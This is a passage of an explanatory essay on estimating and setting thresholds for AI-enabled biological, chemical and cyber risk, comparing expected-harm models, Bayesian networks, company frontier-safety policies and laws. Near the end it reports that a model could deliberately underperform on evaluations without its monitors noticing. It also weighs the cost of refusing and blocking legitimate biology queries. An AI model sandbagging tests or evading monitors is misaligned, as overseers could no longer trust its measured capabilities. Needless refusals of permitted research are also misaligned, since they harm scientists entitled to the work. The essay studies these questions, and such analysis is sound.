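Their more fundamental objection is that nobody can check the answers, because none of the three terms in the expected-harm formula can be observed for sophisticated biological attacks. The team therefore gave no values for the number of attempts or the harm per attack.

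They were less strict about cyberattacks and published an illustrative figure of $67.9 billion a year in AI-enabled harm. That figure counts no benefit from AI used in defence. They found that if defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from common attacks such as phishing, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Outside estimates of the total cost of cybercrime at least limit how far wrong the figure can be, but there is no such total for biology.

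### Whether the two positions conflict

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Righetti estimates the risk if a future AI system passes two demanding tests. He can define those tests however he likes, so he does not need an existing indicator that meets the three criteria. Anterola and colleagues wanted a rule that auditors could apply to current models from any company, which requires an indicator that already exists. They could not use Righetti's figure for this, because nobody has run his trial in the form he describes.

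Righetti disagrees with Anterola and colleagues about how much evidence a numerical estimate needs. Righetti rates the evidence on damage as high because natural epidemics are well documented, even though no one has ever deliberately started an epidemic of this kind. Anterola and colleagues treat the harm from such an attack as hypothetical. The disagreement depends on whether a deliberate epidemic would resemble a natural one. They also disagree about the number of attempts, which Righetti estimates from extremism in general and Anterola and colleagues regard as unobserved.

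Neither side expects more data on past attacks to settle the matter soon. Anterola and colleagues also want structured expert judgement, followed by a Monte Carlo simulation, but they complain that nobody has yet collected such judgements stage by stage in a form that different companies accept. Righetti's estimate is reasonable as an explicit best guess about a hypothetical case, but its range for the AI scenario spans a factor of almost a hundred, so it would be a poor basis for an automatic rule.

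### Bayesian networks

A risk model can also be built as a Bayesian network instead of a chain of stages. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point represents something uncertain, such as an attacker's skill or the success of a stage, and arrows show which things directly influence others. For every point, the assessor specifies how likely each outcome is, given the points that influence it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends these networks for deciding when AI risks become unacceptable, and illustrates the idea with phishing.

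A network can combine different kinds of evidence and update its probabilities when new evidence arrives. In an invented example, assessors think there is a 20% chance that a new model can guide a beginner through a difficult task. A model with this ability passes a certain benchmark 90% of the time, but one without it still passes 50% of the time. If the new model passes, the probability that it has the ability becomes

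$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 0.31$$

Passing the test raises the estimated probability that the model has the ability from 20% to only 31%, because many models without the ability would also pass. Assessors who use a network have to state how informative they think each test is, which a list of benchmark scores doesn't require.

Bayesian networks are precise, but they require many estimates. A point with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination. In their later workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated values and that large networks are hard to compute. They compare Bayesian networks with scenario-based estimation as the two leading proposals, but the methods overlap. Murray and colleagues already use a simple network to combine their stages, though they leave out some links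 for convenience, such as the one between better odds of success and more attackers. A network could include that link, but someone would still have to estimate its strength.

### The dispute over putting numbers on the risk

The main objection to all these models is false precision. A figure like 0.15% looks like a measurement, and people may quote it without its range or its assumptions, as they did with the Lugar survey. The numbers are also hard to refute, because a yearly chance of 1% is compatible with decades without an attack. One of Righetti's reviewers worried that the method would compound errors and said, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

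Defenders reply that verbal judgements rest on the same assumptions but leave them unstated. An assessor who calls a risk "significant" or "low" must have some view of how many people would attempt an attack, but readers cannot see what it is. Murray and colleagues add that such words are harder to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and the statistics show no change, its builders know they have to revise it.

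Righetti's report shows the advantage of printing the inputs to an estimate. Its summary and results section give different values for the operational success of people without PhDs (33% and 26%). Both tables also label this input as the share who would be caught, although the analysis treats it as the share who would succeed. Readers can find these mistakes and ask whether they matter, whereas the same confusion in an expert's unwritten reasoning would have gone unnoticed.

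The tenfold example works less well for biology, where no yearly statistics could reveal the error. Parts of a biological model can still be tested. Murray and colleagues propose registering predictions before uplift studies, and the forecasts of the laboratory trial served much the same purpose. Comparing them with the results showed that the forecasters shared an overestimate of AI's help, but could not show whether they were right about intent or the severity of an epidemic.

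Assessors can also use methods that fall between a precise probability and a vague word. Righetti cites earlier work on terrorism that recommends combining numbers with a description of the threat, keeping models simple and showing the range of expert opinion. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that places risks in broad bands and records the assumptions behind each one. Bands discourage readers from taking small differences seriously, but assessors still need to judge which band a risk belongs in.

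Another objection is that numerical estimates may be useful, but the model isn't worth the effort. Experts asked directly for the chance of an epidemic gave answers close to those calculated from Righetti's six inputs. His reviewers could give a final estimate that differed from what their own inputs implied. Several did, but he found that the model was a good approximation overall. A direct estimate can also include routes to harm that a list of stages leaves out.

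A direct estimate, however, does not show why people disagree. In the later forecasting survey, the middle half of the first estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and readers cannot tell from the totals alone whether the sceptics doubted that anyone would try or that anyone would succeed. With separate inputs, Righetti could trace much of the disagreement to radicalisation and escalation. An assessor can also replace one input when a new trial appears, whereas people who gave only a total have to rethink the whole estimate. These advantages do not make the model's total more accurate than a direct guess, and getting similar answers from both does not show that either is right.

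## Thresholds: when a capability calls for stronger safeguards

Developers have to decide whether to release a model before researchers agree on its expected harm. Several large companies have therefore committed to capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something an AI model might be able to do, and the company promises stronger safeguards once a model can do it. The company then makes a yes-or-no decision instead of an open-ended estimate, but wording the threshold involves much of the same difficulty.

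### An actor, an uplift and a harm

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can do the work of scarce experts a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of that kind.

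OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get without it, to create a known biological or chemical threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the work of creating a threat once someone connects it to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025) has one level for all CBRN threats, based on uplift to actors with low to medium resources.

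Each sentence combines an actor, an uplift and a harm:

| Threshold | Actor | Uplift | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Significant help | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces a specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
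| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | A known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Enables the expert to develop the threat, or does all the work | For the expert, a new threat that could kill millions; for the model alone, a new or regulated one |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Uplift in the company's reference scenarios | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

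The companies largely agree that the first threshold should concern people with little relevant training, but they agree less about how much help counts. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that the High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with suitable degrees, that would be either 100 people or the whole million. The ten-point gain in Righetti's imagined trial would cross the threshold on the first reading but fall far short on the second.

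The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's example baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Using a fixed past year means that small improvements add up. If developers compared each model only with the previous one, models could gradually become dangerous without any single release crossing the threshold. The drawback of a fixed year is that a model can cross the threshold even if it is no better than its competitors.

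OpenAI's thresholds cover chemical and biological threats together, but the company prioritizes biological tests because it judges that biological threats could be more severe. It uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. This is a sensible way to allocate testing, but it means a "High" verdict is weak evidence about chemical threats, where the practical obstacles are different.

### Why capability and expected harm can disagree

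A threshold could instead apply to the harm a model is expected to cause. In an example with invented numbers, a company adds safeguards when a model makes novices at least five times as likely to succeed, and a regulator intervenes when a model adds ten expected deaths a year. The example assumes that every successful attack kills 20,000 people.

One model raises novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 1% and easily crosses the company's threshold. But novices attempt an attack only once a century, so the model adds only 1.8 expected deaths a year. A second model doesn't help novices but raises experts' chance of success from 20% to 22%. Experts make one attempt every ten years, so this model adds 40 expected deaths a year. It crosses the regulator's threshold but not the company's.

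Expected harm can also change while the underlying model's capability stays the same, so the two kinds of threshold can give different results. A good filter reduces expected harm, while a new extremist movement could increase it enough to push an unaltered model over a threshold for expected harm.

Developers can test a model's capability, but they can't observe how many attacks people would attempt, which is a strong practical reason to use capability as the trigger. Anthropic and OpenAI both use capability to decide when to act, then judge risk to decide whether they have done enough. For models at CB-1, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize"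 the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### Radiological and nuclear threats

Most of these thresholds cover only two of the four kinds of CBRN weapon. Anthropic added a threshold for CBRN development to its policy in March 2025, concerning help to state programmes with moderate resources (Anthropic, 2026), but its current thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons.

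OpenAI places nuclear and radiological threats in a "Research Category", for capabilities that do not yet meet its conditions for a formal threshold. To meet them, a capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. That harm must be either immediate or irreversible, and impossible to achieve in the same way without advanced AI. OpenAI doesn't say which of these conditions nuclear and radiological threats fail to meet. If a model could help someone carry out such threats, the company would strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government, taking account of the difficulty of handling classified information.

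There are reasonable grounds for treating these weapons separately. Materials are a larger part of the barrier, and a private company can't easily design or publish a good test when the answers are secret. But without a threshold, no particular test result commits the company to a particular response, and the absence of one doesn't mean the risk has been found to be low.

### Acting without definitive evidence

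The first decisions under these policies came in 2025 and were precautionary. The evidence in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included an uplift trial, probing by experts and several sets of virology tasks. This evidence did not rule out the level of uplift that called for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of Anthropic's packages of safeguards, so the company applied it.

OpenAI warned in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High threshold. It first applied the label to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices. In the *GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI did the same for GPT-5's reasoning model.

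In effect, both companies were asking whether they could show that a model was safe enough, rather than whether they could show it was dangerous. Anthropic had made this explicit in October 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. That argument becomes harder to make as models score near the maximum on the easier tests, even if the models' real effect on novices is small.

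A simple calculation shows why acting under uncertainty can still be right. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, $L$ the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and $C$ the cost of the safeguards. Adding them is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > C$$

If $p$ is 10%, the safeguards are worthwhile as long as the harm they would prevent is more than ten times their cost, even without definitive evidence. But if $L$ is large enough, the same reasoning could justify almost any restriction, even when $p$ is tiny. A developer who relies on this reasoning should therefore estimate how much harm a particular safeguard would prevent, not just how bad an attack would be.

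### The higher thresholds in 2026

By 2026, the hard cases concerned the second threshold, CB-2. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that the model had not reached CB-2, though it found this less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It released the related model Claude Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it was already using.

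The wording of CB-2 affects that verdict. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern", and it now depends on whether a model can replace rare specialists. If significant uplift to well-resourced actors were enough, Mythos 5 without safeguards would have crossed the threshold by Anthropic's own judgement. It doesn't cross the current one, on that same judgement, because a team can gain a great deal from a model and still need the specialist.

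The new wording is better if a shortage of specialists is what prevents new weapons, but it is hard to test whether a model meets it. An evaluator would have to show that a team without the specialist could design, test and use a weapon with the model's help, and nobody can safely run that experiment. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet say in advance, in highly specific detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that the company depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that its reviewers knew of dated from May 2026.

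Anthropic's safeguards have sometimes been more cautious than its classifications. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, partly because sophisticated actors can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Because the company had already restricted most of the relevant uses, a mistaken conclusion that the model fell below the CB-2 threshold would have mattered less.

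OpenAI reached a similar position with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the model is High for biological and chemical threats and Critical for cyberattacks. He notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for High and rose slightly on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the model should be rated Critical in biology, but says he is not confident.

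Several other findings support OpenAI's verdict. The company gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of the model without safeguards and asked them to use open-ended prompts to draw out ideas for new threats. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test but did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

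This evidence covers only part of the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders that helped the company define the main bottlenecks at that level: creative ideation, novel design, help in the laboratory, operational help and laboratory automation. The two experts tested creative ideation. For automation, OpenAI had results from the simulated laboratory work, but it had not yet decided what result would be concerning, so it could not tell from them whether the model was close to the threshold.

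All these verdicts also assume that models do their best when tested. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without its monitors noticing, at least when testers pushed it to evade them. Mowshowitz raises the same worry about GPT-6.2's biology scores. The *Preparedness Framework*'s remedy is to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or else to assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. Assuming such a limit could change a verdict from "not Critical" to "cannot rule out Critical".

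OpenAI could still release a model that reached the Critical threshold in biology. Under its framework, the company commits to halt further development only until it has specified adequate safeguards. When GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in September 2026, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, judged them sufficient and released the model.

### Benchmark lines and if-then rules

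Tying a threshold directly to test scores can reduce the role of judgement. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, uses benchmarks as proxies for dangerous capability. Crossing a "yellow line", which serves as an early warning, calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. Crossing a "red line", which marks intolerable risk, calls for a halt. In 2025, the researchers could not rule out that most of the models they tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. They added that firmer claims would require detailed threat modelling.

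Outsiders can check a benchmark result more easily than a verdict based on confidential expert opinion, and they can apply the same test to every company's models. But a benchmark threshold doesn't specify an actor or a baseline, so it works better as an early warning, where a false alarm leads to further testing, than as a trigger for the most drastic measures. This limitation is a particular problem for CBRN because there is no accepted biological indicator.

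The company thresholds mostly concern general-purpose models, whereas Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) address specialised biological software in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report published in December. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that governments cannot currently respond in near real time. They propose "if-then" rules that link specific hazardous capabilities to policy responses and include steps policymakers can take before a tool reaches those capabilities.

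This fills a gap, because a threshold based on help to novices doesn't suit tools that mainly extend what experts can do. The proposal addresses governments as well as developers. Preparing the response in advance saves time only if someone promptly notices that the "if" condition has been met.

### What the law requires

So far, legislators have mostly required developers to set their own thresholds and explain them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists CBRN as one of four risks that every signatory must consider.

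Under the Code's safety chapter, a company has to test a model's capabilities, develop risk scenarios, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its likelihood and severity. It also has to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and explain when it would consider the risk acceptable. The Code combines both kinds of threshold but lets each company set the levels.

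The European Commission is also paying for its own expertise. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its AI Office chose the non-profit FAR.AI to lead three years of work on CBRN risks. FAR.AI's main partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, which specialises in risk modelling, and the subcontractors include GovAI. They will produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, test leading models and help shape standard reporting procedures. The work could give European officials a common basis for comparing companies' claims. It also covers radiological and nuclear threats, for which the companies' own thresholds are weakest.

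California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for such risks, but it doesn't specify what the thresholds should be.

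New York's legislature used somewhat different figures in the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, and also included harm through CBRN weapons. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

These legal definitions cover much smaller attacks than the companies' policies do. An attack on the scale of Aum Shinrikyo's, with about 20 deaths, could meet California's definition if enough of the injured were seriously hurt, but it would fall far below OpenAI's standard of thousands of dead or gravely injured. A company could therefore satisfy its own policy and still have further legal obligations.

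Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. It covers all of CBRN, but OpenAI's approach is still based on the *Preparedness Framework*, which has no formal threshold for nuclear or radiological threats. Anthropic likewise uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its own policy and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. Separate documents let a company keep its policy focused on the worst outcomes, but readers have to compare them to learn which promise applies to which harm.

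### The cost to legitimate science

The argument for acting early is strongest when safeguards have few drawbacks. Blocking almost all biology queries would hinder useful research, because the same knowledge helps people develop vaccines and study disease. A researcher who can't get an answer may lose time, switch to a less careful company's model or give up on a question. These drawbacks are harder to see than an attack would be, so a developer may underestimate them.

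More precise safeguards can interfere less with legitimate work. OpenAI tested how well its models distinguish harmless from dangerous biology requests. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for handling the most severe requests safely, up from 0.943 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.989 to 0.978. On these tests, safety improved considerably, with a small increase in needless refusals. But the results cover the model's own refusals, and OpenAI's additional filters may block other legitimate work.

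Developers can also give trusted scientists wider access. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections can exempt trusted users from its filters, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes trust-based access to a model for the life sciences. Such access helps established institutions most, because a student or a small laboratory may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate.

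Crossing a threshold should therefore not lead automatically to the broadest possible restriction. Early restrictions are easier to defend if the developer targets them at the tasks that matter most to an attack, reports how much harmless work they block, and relaxes them when better evidence or a more precise filter becomes available.

### Common thresholds and company discretion

Each company currently writes its own threshold, chooses the tests and decides whether its model has crossed it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation that the company's leaders can reject, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final decision.

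A good argument for this discretion is that the science is changing quickly. A legal threshold tied to 2024 benchmarks would already be useless. Anthropic was able to revise its CB-2 threshold within months of concluding that the wording didn't fit the threat it had in mind.

The same flexibility creates a conflict of interest. A company under commercial pressure can loosen a definition just as its models approach it, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the change improves the definition or is an excuse to avoid stronger safeguards. Even if the revision of CB-2 was entirely justified, it illustrates the problem, because the company that would have had to strengthen its safeguards if a model crossed the threshold also decided what counted as crossing it.

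Competition also affects how firmly developers commit to safeguards. Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its policy therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons among the unconditional commitments. The stricter recommendations for CB-2 are conditional. OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model without similar protections, as long as the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

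If every company reasons that its model adds little to what others already offer, the total risk can rise substantially without anyone being responsible for it, even if each company is right. Common thresholds would address this by applying to all developers. Anthropic concludes that third parties should ideally judge developers' safety arguments, and that countries should try to harmonise their standards.

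Regulators could set a common threshold by agreeing on the actor, the baseline year and the size of the harm, which change slowly, and leave the tests to be updated with each generation of models. Companies would then at least be answering the same question. Such a system would also need independent reviewers who could see the confidential evidence. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if a model has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the company has significantly redacted the report. Reaching CB-1 or CB-2 does not make a review mandatory, although the trust that helps oversee the company can ask for one at any time.
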